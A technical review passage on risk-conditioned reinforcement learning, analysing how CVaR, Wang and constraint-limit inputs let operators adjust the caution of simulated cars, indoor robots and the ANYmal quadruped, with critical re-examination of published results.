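Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested the method on a much simpler car. It starts from rest on a straight line and loses 10 points of reward per time step until it reaches the goal, where it receives 370. At each step above the speed limit, it loses another 25 with probability 0.2. They trained three agents, two of which were meant to maximise CVaR at α = 0.1.

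| Agent | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Mean return | Steps above the limit | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile critic, cautious | 48.0 | 48.0 | 0 | 33 |
| Method of Tang and colleagues | 15.8 | 79.8 | 13 | 24 |
| Risk-neutral | 15.6 | 79.8 | 13 | 24 |

The agent trained with Tang and colleagues' method drove just like the risk-neutral agent. Armengol Urpí and colleagues attribute this to the method's assumption of a normal distribution, which they say led the agent to underestimate the variance of fast driving and so overestimate its CVaR.

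The numbers do not fit this explanation well. Thirteen independent chances of losing 25, each with probability 0.2, have a combined standard deviation of 25 × √(13 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 36. The usual formula then gives fast driving a CVaR of 79.8 − 1.75 × 36, or about 17, which is close to the measured 15.8 and far below the 48 available to a slow car. An agent that assumed a normal distribution with the right variance would therefore have correctly chosen to drive slowly. If the printed multiplier is taken literally, the CVaR of fast driving is 79.8 − 0.74 × 36, or about 53, and the agent would speed. Using the printed formula literally could explain the result, but so could a critic that had learned the variance badly, and these calculations do not establish what Tang and colleagues ran in 2019.

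The same researchers adapted the method to learn from fixed datasets and compared it with their own. On one dataset, for a simulated two-legged runner that risked a penalty at high speed, the adapted method had almost the same mean return as theirs (316 against 331) but a much lower CVaR at α = 0.1 (76 against 214). On a comparable dataset for a one-legged hopper, its mean return was only 69, against 1482 for theirs. The agent had barely learned to hop, so the hopper comparison does not show how well the adapted method handles risk.

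In the toy car and the runner, many small penalties add up, and their sum is close to normally distributed. A collision is a single rare event, which a normal distribution describes poorly. If a drive returns 10 except for a 1% chance of −100, the mean is 8.9 and the standard deviation is 10.9. At α = 0.1, the true CVaR is −1, but the normal formula gives about −10. At α = 0.01, the true value is −100, but the formula gives about −20. The Gaussian critic is too pessimistic at the moderate level and far too optimistic at the level where an operator most wants protection. It also counts unusually high returns as risk. If the crash is replaced with a 1% chance of 120, the formula gives about −8 at α = 0.1, though no drive returns less than 10.

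*Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had identified the assumption that returns are normally distributed as a limitation, and later systems mostly dropped it. Armengol Urpí and colleagues used a critic that predicts quantiles of the return and averaged the lower ones, and *RAMAC* (2025) still computes CVaR this way. *RACER* (2024), which trains a real vehicle to drive fast over uneven ground, uses a critic that assigns a probability to each return in a fixed list. Both kinds of critic can represent a small, separate chance of disaster if they learn it correctly.

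In Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, Yang, Simão and colleagues applied the risk measure to harm instead of the return. A separate safety critic predicts the harm an agent will cause, and training limits the CVaR of that harm. When a single return combines collisions with lost time, as in many driving tasks, a low α makes the agent guard against long delays as well as crashes. With a separate safety critic, the risk level applies only to crashes.

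## An indoor robot compared with separately trained policies

The risk-conditioned soft actor-critic of Choi and colleagues gives a small wheeled robot an adjustable risk level, as Tang and colleagues had done for a simulated car. Its critic predicts quantiles of the return instead of a mean and a variance. Choi and colleagues also used the same algorithm to train separate policies, each for a single risk level. Comparing these with the risk-conditioned policy shows whether training one policy for every level makes it perform worse.

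The robot drives through a series of waypoints among obstacles. At each step it can earn up to about 0.7 points by driving fast and straight towards the next waypoint. It earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 10 for each collision. The robot detects obstacles up to 3 m away. The researchers restricted its view in two ways. The narrow sensor covers roughly the quarter circle ahead, and the sparse sensor gives one reading every 20 degrees all the way round.

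### How the risk level enters the networks

Soft actor-critic is a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as speeds. It trains a policy, called the actor, together with a critic, and rewards the policy for varying its actions so that the agent keeps exploring. Other researchers had already added a distributional critic to the algorithm, but each policy they trained handled only one risk level.

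Choi and colleagues supply the risk level α to both networks as 64 cosines (of πα, 2πα, 3πα and so on), which a network layer turns into 128 multipliers. Each multiplier scales one of 128 numbers that summarise what the robot has observed so far. The risk level can therefore strengthen or suppress particular features, such as one that responds to a nearby obstacle. Naver Labs, the company that ran the project, says in *Risk-Sensitive Robot Navigation* (2021) that a network given α as a single number would not generalise well enough from one risk level to another.

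The critic also receives a fraction τ and predicts the corresponding quantile of the return. To estimate CVaR, the algorithm draws random fractions between 0 and 1, multiplies each by α, and averages the critic's predicted quantiles at these scaled fractions. The actor learns to choose actions for which this average is high. Like the car's method, this does not necessarily maximise the CVaR of the whole episode.

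The researchers trained a second version with a power-law risk measure, which reduces the weight of good returns gradually instead of cutting them off. At a setting of −1, the worst return counts double, and the weight falls evenly to zero at the best return. At −2, the worst return counts triple and the weight falls faster.

### Stored and redrawn risk levels

As with the car, each training episode has its own α, here drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The algorithm saves the observation, action, reward and next observation from every step as an experience. The networks then learn from random batches of 100 saved experiences, many of them old. Both networks need an α as input, so the algorithm has to attach one to each experience. Choi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing it. The stored variant reuses the α from the episode that produced the experience, and the redrawing variant draws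 a new α for each experience at every update.

Redrawing is valid because α affects which actions the robot chooses but not their consequences. If a robot at α = 0.9 drives close to a cabinet, the same action at α = 0.2 would have carried the same risk of collision. The critic's learning target is the reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state, and only that prediction depends on α, since it assumes that the robot continues at the redrawn level. One experience can therefore be used to train the networks for many levels, and they can learn cautious behavior from situations that a cautious robot would seldom get into.

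Redrawing the level also weakens Zhang and colleagues' objection to keeping one level throughout an episode, because the networks learn how to continue at α = 0.2 from places the robot reached at α = 0.9. The networks still treat the new level as fixed from then on.

### Results in simulation

Every agent trained for 5,000 episodes and 100,000 weight updates in 500 randomly generated environments. The researchers tested each setting for 500 episodes, ten in each of 50 environments not used in training. For each sensor, one conditioned network covered all levels of CVaR and another covered all levels of the power-law measure. The separate policies covered two levels of each measure.

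At these matched settings, the conditioned networks with redrawn levels averaged 0.64 collisions per episode with the narrow sensor, against 0.91 for the separate policies. With the sparse sensor, they averaged 0.26 against 0.68. The conditioned networks' average reward was higher with the narrow sensor (470 against 425) and slightly lower with the sparse one (488 against 493).

The stored variant averaged 0.95 collisions using the narrow sensor and 0.44 using the sparse one. With the narrow sensor, conditioning therefore reduced collisions only when the algorithm also redrew the levels. The next table compares the redrawing variant with the separate policies at each setting.

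| Sensor and setting | Collisions, conditioned | Collisions, separate | Reward, conditioned | Reward, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, CVaR at α = 0.25 | 0.67 | 1.05 | 403.9 | 431.9 |
| Narrow, CVaR at α = 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 452.0 | 299.6 |
| Narrow, power law at −2 | 0.50 | 1.14 | 509.4 | 469.2 |
| Narrow, power law at −1 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 514.7 | 499.4 |
| Sparse, CVaR at α = 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 487.8 | 417.2 |
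| Sparse, CVaR at α = 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 507.6 | 515.4 |
| Sparse, power law at −2 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 473.4 | 525.5 |
| Sparse, power law at −1 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 482.2 | 513.3 |

The conditioned networks collided less often than the separate policies in seven of the eight comparisons. The reward averages are less informative because one weak policy strongly affects each of them. With the narrow sensor, the separate policy for α = 0.75 scored only 299.6, and excluding that setting reduces the conditioned networks' average lead from 45 points to about 9. With the sparse sensor, the separate policy for α = 0.25 was the weak one. In the other three settings, the separate policies scored about 30 points more than the conditioned networks, although they collided more. A collision subtracts only 10 points from a total of 400 to 500, so reward mostly measures progress along the route.

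The number of collisions also varies a great deal between episodes. With the narrow sensor, the separate policy for the power-law setting of −2 had a mean of 1.14 collisions and a standard deviation of 4.02, so at least one episode must have had 16 or more, probably because the robot got stuck and kept hitting the same obstacle. If all the episodes were independent, the standard error would be about 0.07 for the difference of 0.27 collisions with the narrow sensor, and about 0.03 for the difference of 0.42 with the sparse sensor. But groups of ten episodes share an environment, which could make the true standard errors up to three times as large. Even then, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference with the sparse sensor, but it might explain the one with the narrow sensor.

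These errors don't include variation between training runs. The same algorithm can produce a better or worse policy when it starts from different random numbers, and Choi and colleagues appear to have trained each agent only once. For comparison, *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* reports 30 independent training runs for a grid-world agent that also works at several CVaR levels. The two conditioned networks with the narrow sensor give some idea of how much single runs can differ. At the matched settings, the CVaR network earned 428 on average and the power-law network earned 512. This 84-point gap may be due to the risk measure or to chance, but it is nearly twice the gap between conditioned and separate training.

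Some of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning also has little to do with caution. At α = 1, the conditioned CVaR network should be indifferent to risk, yet it averaged 1.15 collisions with the narrow sensor and 0.55 with the sparse one, compared with 1.76 and 1.62 for ordinary soft actor-critic. The network may have learned better because it predicted a whole distribution or because it practiced at many risk levels. A separate distributional policy trained at α = 1 would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not include one.

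### Whether a lower level made the robot more careful

Choi and colleagues report that collisions rose with α for CVaR. With the sparse sensor, the conditioned network's average rose at every step, from 0.19 collisions at α = 0.25 to 0.29 at 0.5, 0.42 at 0.75 and 0.55 at 1. With the narrow sensor, the averages at the same levels were 0.67, 0.59, 0.81 and 1.15. The lowest level therefore did not have the fewest collisions, though the difference between the first two averages is within the noise. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.25 with this sensor reduced the reward by about a tenth, from 451 to 404, with no measurable gain in safety.

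Reward was also more variable at α = 0.25, with a standard deviation of 186 against 125 at α = 0.5. Because the mean was lower too, the worst quarter of episodes was probably worse at α = 0.25, even though the lower setting is meant to protect that quarter. The published results don't include the CVaR, which would settle this. Naver Labs acknowledges that it would be natural to compare the agents on the objectives they try to optimise.

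The separate policies followed their risk levels less consistently than the conditioned networks did. In three of the four pairs in the table, the separate policy trained to be more cautious had more collisions. For the conditioned networks, the more cautious setting had fewer collisions in three pairs and the same number in the fourth. Random differences between the separate policies' training runs can hide the effect of α. A conditioned network uses the same weights at every level, which may make its response to α more consistent even when its overall performance is no better.

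No setting made the robot safe. The lowest rate in any test was 0.17 collisions per episode, or about one every 14 minutes of simulated driving. Naver Labs calls the collision rates disappointing and attributes them partly to the simulated robot's sparse arrangement of low-cost sensors.

### The office course

The researchers also tested the agents on a real robot whose front depth cameras matched the narrow sensor. The robot drove a 53.7 m course through an office once in each direction at each setting. The times below are in seconds, with the forward run first.

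| Setting | Conditioned | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at α = 0.25 | 107, 114 | 141, 128 |
| CVaR at α = 0.75 | 112, 109 | 104, 114 |
| Power law at −2 | 110, 116 | 109, 104 |
| Power law at −1 | 107, 107 | 111, 104 |

The conditioned robot took between 107 and 116 seconds, and the separate policies took between 104 and 141. The separate policies' range is wider only because of the one for α = 0.25. The other three took between 104 and 114 seconds, about as wide a range as the conditioned robot's. The difference is therefore weak evidence that conditioning narrows the range of behaviour, which could happen if a network that has to serve all risk levels settled on a compromise and never learned strong caution.

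The slow policy doesn't look like a good example of caution either. Naver Labs describes it as wavering hesitantly from side to side whenever it approached an obstacle. In simulation with the narrow sensor, the separate policy for α = 0.25 collided more often than both the conditioned network at the same level and the separate policy for α = 0.75. It had no collisions in the office, but neither did the conditioned robot at α = 0.25, which was 48 seconds faster over the two runs. The separate policy seems to have been poorly trained, and there is little sign that using the conditioned network instead lost anything useful.

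However, the office runs also give little evidence that the operator could adjust the conditioned robot's caution. Its total time for both directions was 221 seconds at both α = 0.25 and α = 0.75. The course takes about 90 seconds each way at the robot's top speed of 0.6 m/s, so the times could not have been much shorter, but a more cautious robot could easily have taken longer. The conditioned robot had two collisions in eight runs, both at the less cautious settings, while the separate policies had none in eight runs and ordinary soft actor-critic had five in two. Two collisions are too few to show an effect of α, so the evidence for adjustable caution comes from the simulation. The tests also did not go below α = 0.25, and a narrowed range of caution would probably be easier to see at lower values.

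### The cost in training data

In *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues (2021) write that conditioning a policy by training it across uniformly distributed risk levels "dramatically increases the number of observations" and so the computation needed. They present their own agent, which sets its risk level from its uncertainty, as needing less computation. They did not test the claimed increase, and they explain in a footnote that they could not compare the two methods because the code of Choi and colleagues was not public.

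The objection has some logic. Levels within 0.05 of α = 0.25 make up a tenth of the range, so only about 500 of the 5,000 training episodes would have used one of them, whereas a separate policy trains on all 5,000 at its own level. With redrawing, every episode can contribute to every level, but only about a tenth of the experiences in each batch have an α that close to 0.25. The conditioned network can match the separate policies only if what it learns at one level also helps at others.

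In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, the conditioned networks had fewer collisions on average than the separately trained policies, with the same number of episodes and updates as each separate policy. Conditioning therefore didn't require dramatically more data, at least for this robot and this range of levels. It may still have disadvantages, because the researchers compared the agents at only one stopping point. The separate policies might have overtaken the conditioned networks with more training, or they might have reached their final performance much earlier.

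Liu and colleagues found that 1,000 updates of a small language model took about 1.4 hours with conditioning and 1.3 hours without, an increase of 8%. The extra input therefore adds little time to each update, but this doesn't establish how many updates a conditioned model needs.

### Later comparisons

The closest study to a replication is *Risk-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* by Yoo, Park and Woo (2024), which ran the algorithm of Choi and colleagues on other tasks and compared it with agents trained for a single risk measure. They scored the agents by the risk measure instead of by mean reward and collisions. The conditioned agent scored about 24% lower than the separately trained ones on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with noise added to its rewards, but about 53% higher on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker.

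Yoo and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration. An agent that trains at many levels tries both bold and timid behaviour, which helps if good solutions are hard to find. If they are easy to find, the changing level only adds noise. This explanation fits their ranking of the tasks by how much exploration matters, but three simulated bodies are a small sample. The explanation could also account for the indoor robot's results, since redrawing lets the agent train its cautious settings on bold episodes. The loss on HalfCheetah shows that the indoor robot's advantage does not carry over to every task.

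Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, trained a wheeled robot with an arm to accept a risk level during use. They compared it only with risk-neutral policies, not with policies trained separately for each risk level. They could not train the CVaR version to pick up a cube, but they could train a version with the Wang risk measure, which gives good returns less weight without ignoring them. They suspect the CVaR version failed because CVaR is known to be difficult to train with. But they had no CVaR policy trained at a fixed level, so the failure could instead have come from having to learn levels from 0.01 to 1 together.

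Liu and colleagues ran a better-controlled study on language models, with results over five random seeds. They trained the conditioned model at levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and it scored slightly lower than models trained by the same method for one level each. They then tested it at the levels in between, against models trained for those levels with an older method. On a task where higher scores mean less harmful answers, the conditioned model scored 8.54 at α = 0.2 and 9.19 at α = 0.8, against 8.58 and 9.21 for the separate models. These differences are far smaller than the standard deviations of about 0.2.

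That task is a weak test of adjustment, however, because a single model trained only at α = 0.1 scored 8.48 and 9.14 at the same two levels. A user who never changed the setting would have lost almost nothing. A task in which the model completes film reviews in a positive tone separates the levels more clearly. At α = 0.8, the conditioned model scored 0.90 and the model trained at α = 0.1 scored 0.79. At α = 0.2, the conditioned model scored 0.67 and the model trained at α = 0.9 scored 0.29. The standard deviations for this task are between 0.19 and 0.26, so only the advantage at α = 0.2 is fairly convincing.

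## A legged robot whose operator sets its caution

The indoor robot drove about as fast at α = 0.25 as at α = 0.75 in its office runs. A setting's effect is easier to see when a legged robot faces a high step, because the robot either climbs or stays where it is. In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) trained one policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The operator's command to the policy includes a risk parameter, along with the desired walking velocity and turning rate. The researchers wanted an amateur to be able to steer the robot safely at a cautious setting, while bolder settings kept its full abilities available.

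### The Wang measure

CVaR can make an agent neutral or cautious. The Wang measure, which comes from insurance pricing, can also make it risk-seeking. In an ordinary mean, the worst fraction τ of returns has a total weight of τ. The Wang measure changes this weight to

g(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + β),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, as before, and β is the risk parameter (unrelated to the β of entropic risk). At β = 0 the measure is the mean. A positive β moves weight towards the bad returns, and a negative β moves it towards the good ones.

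Schneider and colleagues trained with β between −1.5 and 1.5. At 1.5, the worst tenth of returns has 59% of the weight and the better half has 7%. For delivery route A, which returned −20 one time in ten and 10 otherwise, the Wang value is −7.6 at β = 1.5, 7 at β = 0 and 9.9 at β = −1.5. Route B always returned 5, so an agent prefers B to A once β exceeds about 0.31. If returns are normally distributed, the Wang measure equals the mean minus β standard deviations, which makes β = 1.5 as cautious as CVaR at α ≈ 0.17.

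### How the measure enters training

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard algorithm for training walking robots. It runs the current policy for a while, then makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, with a limit on how much each update can change the policy. The advantage measures how much better an action turned out. Its calculation starts from the difference

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

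where V(s) is the critic's estimate of the return from state s. The advantage adds up these differences over the following steps, with a factor λ between 0 and 1 that reduces the influence of later ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + λγδₜ₊₁ + (λγ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

In ordinary PPO, V is the mean return. Schneider and colleagues used a critic that predicts quantiles of the return and replaced V with the Wang value of the predicted distribution. They call the result distributional proximal policy optimisation. During training, they drew β at random together with the velocity command.

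Suppose the robot stands before a step. Lifting a leg onto it leads to a state with the same returns as route A, and staying put leads to a state with a guaranteed return of 5. At β = 0 the first state is worth 7, so training makes climbing more likely. At β = 1.5 it is worth −7.6, so training makes staying put more likely.

The risk measure has less influence when λ is close to 1. At λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the collected rewards, the estimate for the last recorded state, and −V(sₜ), which is the same for every action. The robot's caution therefore depends on λ and the length of the recorded stretch as well as on β. As with the car and the indoor robot, the method does not necessarily maximise the risk measure of the whole episode's return.

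A pessimistic estimate could even make the robot bolder. If a fall ends the episode, the robot loses the value of everything that would have followed, and a lower estimate of that value makes the loss smaller. In the master's thesis *UPPS-RL*, Yang (2025) rebuilt the method for a simulated Unitree Go1, another four-legged robot. The setting that made the robot cautious shifted the critic's distribution towards higher returns, which Yang attributes to the advantage calculation. Schneider and colleagues label β = −1.5 as risk-averse in their hardware results, although their formula makes it risk-seeking. These discrepancies may only be sign errors in the papers or the code, but an operator should test which end of the range is cautious. The settings below are therefore named after the behaviour the researchers report.

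### Which commands the robot refuses

The researchers steered a simulated robot around an obstacle course. The shortest route went down steep stairs, over a barrier and into a pit.

| Obstacle | Cautious setting | Bold setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs down, 25 cm steps | Descended safely on every attempt | Fell on most attempts |
| Barrier, 55 cm high | Refused | Always tried and usually got over, but sometimes got stuck or fell |
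| Pit, 85 cm deep | Refused | Always stepped in and often crashed |

An operator could follow the shortest route by choosing the cautious setting for the stairs and the bold one for the barrier and the pit. At the barrier, the operator could instead keep the cautious setting and have the robot walk around. The researchers did not report how many attempts they made.

An over-cautious robot refuses an obstacle: it stands in front of it and does not respond to the forward command. It loses the reward for following the command, but it still earns the reward for staying alive and avoids the penalties of a crash. The policy outputs only joint positions, so the operator cannot tell from them whether a motionless robot has refused, lost its connection or developed a fault. The operator then has to judge whether the robot can cross the obstacle, which an amateur may find hard, and either find a detour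 or choose a bolder setting. An operator who chooses the bolder setting also has to restore the cautious one before the next stairs.

### Return, falls and walking speed

To check whether the distributional critic made learning worse, Schneider and colleagues trained ten policies with each of three algorithms. After 20,000 iterations, their method had an average return of 27.62, against 27.86 for PPO and 21.1 for a distributional version of soft actor-critic. They used training settings that other researchers had tuned for PPO. Their method maximised the ordinary mean in this test, so the result does not measure how much performance a policy loses by learning a range of risk settings. Groom and colleagues point out that a conditioned policy at its neutral setting can differ from one trained only to be neutral, because training at many risk settings leads the robot into different situations.

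To compare risk settings, Schneider and colleagues placed 72 simulated robots on each section of terrain and commanded them to walk forward at 1 m/s. At bolder settings, the robots followed the commanded velocity more closely than at cautious ones, but more of their episodes ended early. The researchers give the values only in a graph.

The average return generally rose with caution, even though a neutral policy is supposed to have the highest average return. The researchers suggest that bold policies keep attempting high-reward actions that often fail. This explains why the bold settings did badly, but not why the cautious ones beat the neutral one. Part of the reason may be that training discounted later rewards and the test did not, so an early fall reduced the return more in the test. Someone who chose the setting by return alone would have picked a cautious one, even if the robot then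 would not climb.

The comparison used one training run per method, and its confidence intervals cover only differences between starting positions.

### Changing the reward instead of the risk

A simpler way to make a robot adjustable is to train its policy on a range of reward weights, with the weight as an input. Schneider and colleagues built two such baselines with ordinary PPO. In the first, the operator's number multiplies the reward for following the commanded velocity by a factor from 0 to 2. The second treats the separate reward terms at each step, such as velocity tracking and energy use, as if they were equally likely outcomes and combines them with the Wang measure. This baseline could not learn to walk with β outside −0.25 to 0.25.

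Both baselines showed the expected trade-off between falls and following the command, but their returns were significantly lower than those of the risk-conditioned policy. The second baseline was much worse, with many early terminations and large velocity errors. The first baseline stopped walking at its most cautious setting, where the weight of zero meant the robot received no reward for following the command.

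These results do not rule out reward weights. Starting the range at 0.5 would have avoided the zero weight, and varying the penalty for collisions might have been a fairer test of caution. A stronger argument for risk conditioning is that a reward weight changes the value of walking on all terrain, including flat ground, whereas a risk measure has little effect where the return is nearly certain. In Yang's simulation, the risk-conditioned robot crossed flat ground in all 40 trials at each of five settings.

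### Steps in front of the real robot

The researchers then commanded the real ANYmal to walk up steps at 1.2 m/s. Below, a failure means that the robot tried to climb the step but did not make it up, whether or not it fell. The counts are inferred from the published percentages, which fit eight tries per setting at the lower step and seven at the higher one, although the paper's text gives seven for the lower step and eight for the higher.

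| Step and setting | Refused | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 cm, cautious | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 27 cm, neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 27 cm, bold | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 41 cm, cautious | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 41 cm, neutral | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 41 cm, bold | 0 | 7 | 0 |

At 41 cm, the cautious setting prevented most of the failed attempts. The difference between six refusals in seven tries and none in seven is unlikely to be due to chance. At 27 cm, the bold setting had the most successes and the fewest failures, perhaps because a robot that hesitates on a step it could climb is more likely to get stuck. But with eight tries per setting, this difference could easily be due to chance.

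When set to be bold, the robot usually got over a 55 cm barrier in simulation, but the real one failed every time at 41 cm. The policy had learned to estimate risk in the simulator, so an operator who learned what each setting could do in simulation would have been overconfident with the real robot.

### The method on other robots

Yang counted refusals on more kinds of terrain, with 40 simulated trials per setting and a commanded speed of 1 m/s. The table shows percentages for climbing 8 cm steps and descending 12 cm ones. The Go1 is a smaller robot, and Yang trained it on steps of up to 15 cm.

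| Setting | Up: refused | Up: failed | Up: succeeded | Down: refused | Down: failed | Down: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | 95 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Cautious | 55 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 65 | 35 |
| Neutral | 7.5 | 2.5 | 90 | 0 | 65 | 35 |
| Bold | 2.5 | 7.5 | 90 | 0 | 45 | 55 |
| Boldest | 0 | 15 | 85 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

On the way up, moving from neutral to the first cautious setting halved the success rate and prevented one failure in 40 trials. On the way down, the robot never refused, and the most cautious setting failed twice as often as the boldest. This is the reverse of ANYmal's behaviour on the simulated stairs. Yang attributes it to training, where rolling over on the way down ends the episode at once, before the robot can collect further penalties. The risk then lowers all the predicted returns instead of adding a few very bad ones, so a risk measure has little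 effect. An operator therefore cannot assume that a cautious setting is safer on every obstacle.

Neither study reports the average over the worst runs, which a cautious setting is meant to improve. Groom and colleagues measured it for their simulated wheeled robot with an arm, in 800 attempts to pick up a cube near the edge of its reach. Cautious settings had a better average over the worst fifth of attempts. Bold settings had a higher overall average because the robot grasped the cube sooner, though some grasps were poor.

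Most other work on legged robots does not let the operator set the caution. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) trains policies for specific risk preferences, and *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) selects among several trained policies for the Unitree Go2. *Bipedalism for Quadrupedal Robots* (2025) uses a risk-adaptive method to make a four-legged robot walk on two legs, where unexpected pushes can easily destabilise a policy trained only for average return. Groom and colleagues also cite a 2025 application of risk-aware learning to humanoid walking.

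### Settings outside the training range

Schneider and colleagues write that values of β outside the training range gave stable behaviour that was even more cautious or even bolder. They give no measurements and do not say how far outside the range they went.

The Wang measure is used only in training. When the robot is in use, β is only an input to the policy network, so setting it to 3 does not make the robot maximise the Wang measure at 3. The network extrapolates from the pattern it learned for β between −1.5 and 1.5, and training does not guarantee that this pattern holds outside that range.

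Groom and colleagues trained with β from −1 to 1 and found that risk-aware behaviour degraded even within that range, at both ends. Their CVaR policies, trained at levels down to α = 0.01, became much worse below α = 0.05. They suspect that the value estimates are noisy at such low levels because they depend on too small a part of the predicted distribution. The Wang measure has a similar problem at high β, giving the worst 1% of returns 20% of the weight at β = 1.5 and 75% at β = 3. Yang kept β within ±1.5 because larger values would put most of the weight on the extremes for little additional benefit.

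To rely on settings outside the trained range, an operator would need counts of falls and refusals at closely spaced values of β, from several training runs and on each kind of terrain. The tests should include flat ground, because a robot that has stopped walking altogether would also look stable. They should also include a policy trained on the wider range, to check whether the untrained settings produce the same behaviour as trained ones. Training on the wider range is probably easier than running these tests, because the algorithm already draws β at random. The operator's control could then exclude the ends of the trained range, where Groom and colleagues saw the behaviour degrade.

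## Policies that take a failure limit or a whole risk criterion as input

An operator who sets α for the indoor robot or β for ANYmal does not know how many collisions or falls to expect. The same setting can lead to few collisions in a wide corridor and many in a crowded office. Many operators would find it easier to name a failure rate they can accept, such as one collision in a hundred trips. Several research groups have therefore trained policies that take such a limit as an input instead of α.

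These methods separate harm from reward. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The agent then maximises its expected return subject to

E[total cost] ≤ L,

where L is the limit. If a collision ends the episode and there is no discounting, the expected total cost is the probability of a collision. Most methods for this problem fix L before training, so a new limit means training again, just as a new α or ε does.

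### A budget that changes during the episode

*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) gives the policy L as a starting budget. At each step, the policy chooses an action and a budget for the next step. The critic predicts the expected return and expected cost of each pair. The policy then takes the pair with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost is within the budget, or a random mixture of two pairs.

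Suppose a car can stay behind a slow lorry, with an expected cost of 0.1 and a return of 2, or overtake, with an expected cost of 0.5 and a return of 10. If its expected cost is limited to 0.2, it overtakes with probability (0.2 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1) = 0.25. Its expected cost is then 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2. This meets the limit only on average over many runs, because the expected cost is still 0.5 on the runs in which the car overtakes.

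The training data has to cover both cautious and bold behaviour, so the algorithm draws the starting budget uniformly from the whole range. Carrara and colleagues tested this in a small maze with a risky, high-reward corridor and a safe, low-reward one. When the agent explored only for reward, nearly all its data came from the risky corridor, and the resulting policy did badly at low budgets. With random budgets, the data covered both corridors and the policy did well at every budget.

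They then tried a simulated phone system that fills in a three-item form. It can ask for an item by voice, which risks mishearing the answer, or ask the caller to type it on a keypad, which may make the caller hang up. Only hang-ups count as cost. The system stayed within every budget. In one sample dialogue with a budget of 0, it kept asking by voice until it ran out of turns and never completed the form. A limit covers only the failures that the designers have counted as costs, so it did not prevent this one.

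In a driving task, the cost was the share of time the car spent in the oncoming lane. The policy exceeded its limit there, with a measured cost of about 0.1 on a budget of 0. Carrara and colleagues attribute this to a critic that underestimated the cost. On both tasks, the single model did almost as well as a set of ten policies, each trained with a different fixed penalty on cost. Carrara and colleagues could not prove that training always converges, although it did in their experiments.

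### A bound on the probability of collision

*Risk Conditioned Neural Motion Planning* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) sets a limit on the probability that a robot collides at any point on its way to a goal. Older planners often add up the collision risks of each step, which overstates the total. Ten steps with a 5% risk each add up to 50%, but the probability of at least one collision is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A planner that adds the risks therefore takes a longer route than the limit requires.

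Huang and colleagues trained a second critic to predict the correct probability, using the recursion

risk now = risk of this step + (1 − risk of this step) × expected risk from the next state.

They added a penalty to the policy's training objective that applies only when the predicted risk exceeds L and is proportional to the excess. During training they drew L uniformly between 0 and 1, so no test used a limit outside the training range. They also tested each policy in the maze where it had trained.

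| Robot and maze | Requested limit | Measured collision rate | Path length (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, one obstacle | 0.1 | 0.055 | 8.04 |
| Simple robot, one obstacle | 0.2 | 0.125 | 7.75 |
| Simple robot, one obstacle | 0.3 | 0.242 | 7.52 |
| Car-like robot, two rooms | 0.1 | 0.076 | 9.00 |
| Car-like robot, two rooms | 0.2 | 0.142 | 8.00 |
| Car-like robot, two rooms | 0.3 | 0.214 | 8.00 |

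All six rates are below their limits. For the simple robot, each rate comes from 500 simulated runs, and the margins are too large to be due to chance. A planner that adds up the step risks stayed even further below its limits in the first maze, with collision rates of 0.024, 0.051 and 0.071, but its paths were 2% to 5% longer.

The policy may have stayed so far below the limit of 0.1 because the risk critic overestimated the risk. In the published equations, the critic receives the state and the action but not L, so its prediction is the same for every limit, even though the robot's later driving depends on the limit. At a low limit, that driving is safer than the average over all limits, so the predicted risk would be too high and the policy would be more careful than necessary. At high limits, the predicted risk would be too low, but Huang and colleagues report no results above 0.3.

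Raising the limit from 0.2 to 0.3 increased the car-like robot's collision rate by half without shortening its path. The training objective doesn't reward the policy for staying further below its limit. Carrara and colleagues' definition of the best policy avoids this problem by requiring the lowest cost among policies with equal return.

The penalty also does not guarantee that the policy meets the limit, because the policy will exceed it if a shortcut earns more than the penalty takes away. Some limits, such as L = 0, are impossible to meet, because the simulated robot's movements include random errors of unlimited size and so no route has zero risk. The network still produces an action when given L = 0.

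### Limits for which the agent collected no data

In *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested simulated robots at cost limits the robots had not used while collecting data. The robots (a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant") earn reward for running or circling and incur costs for leaving a permitted area or, in the running tasks, for going too fast. They collected data at limits of 20, 40 and 60 per episode, and the researchers then tested them at limits from 10 to 70.

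The method has two parts. The first is a critic that keeps the effect of the limit separate from the effect of the situation:

Q(s, a, L) = ψ(s, a) · z(L).

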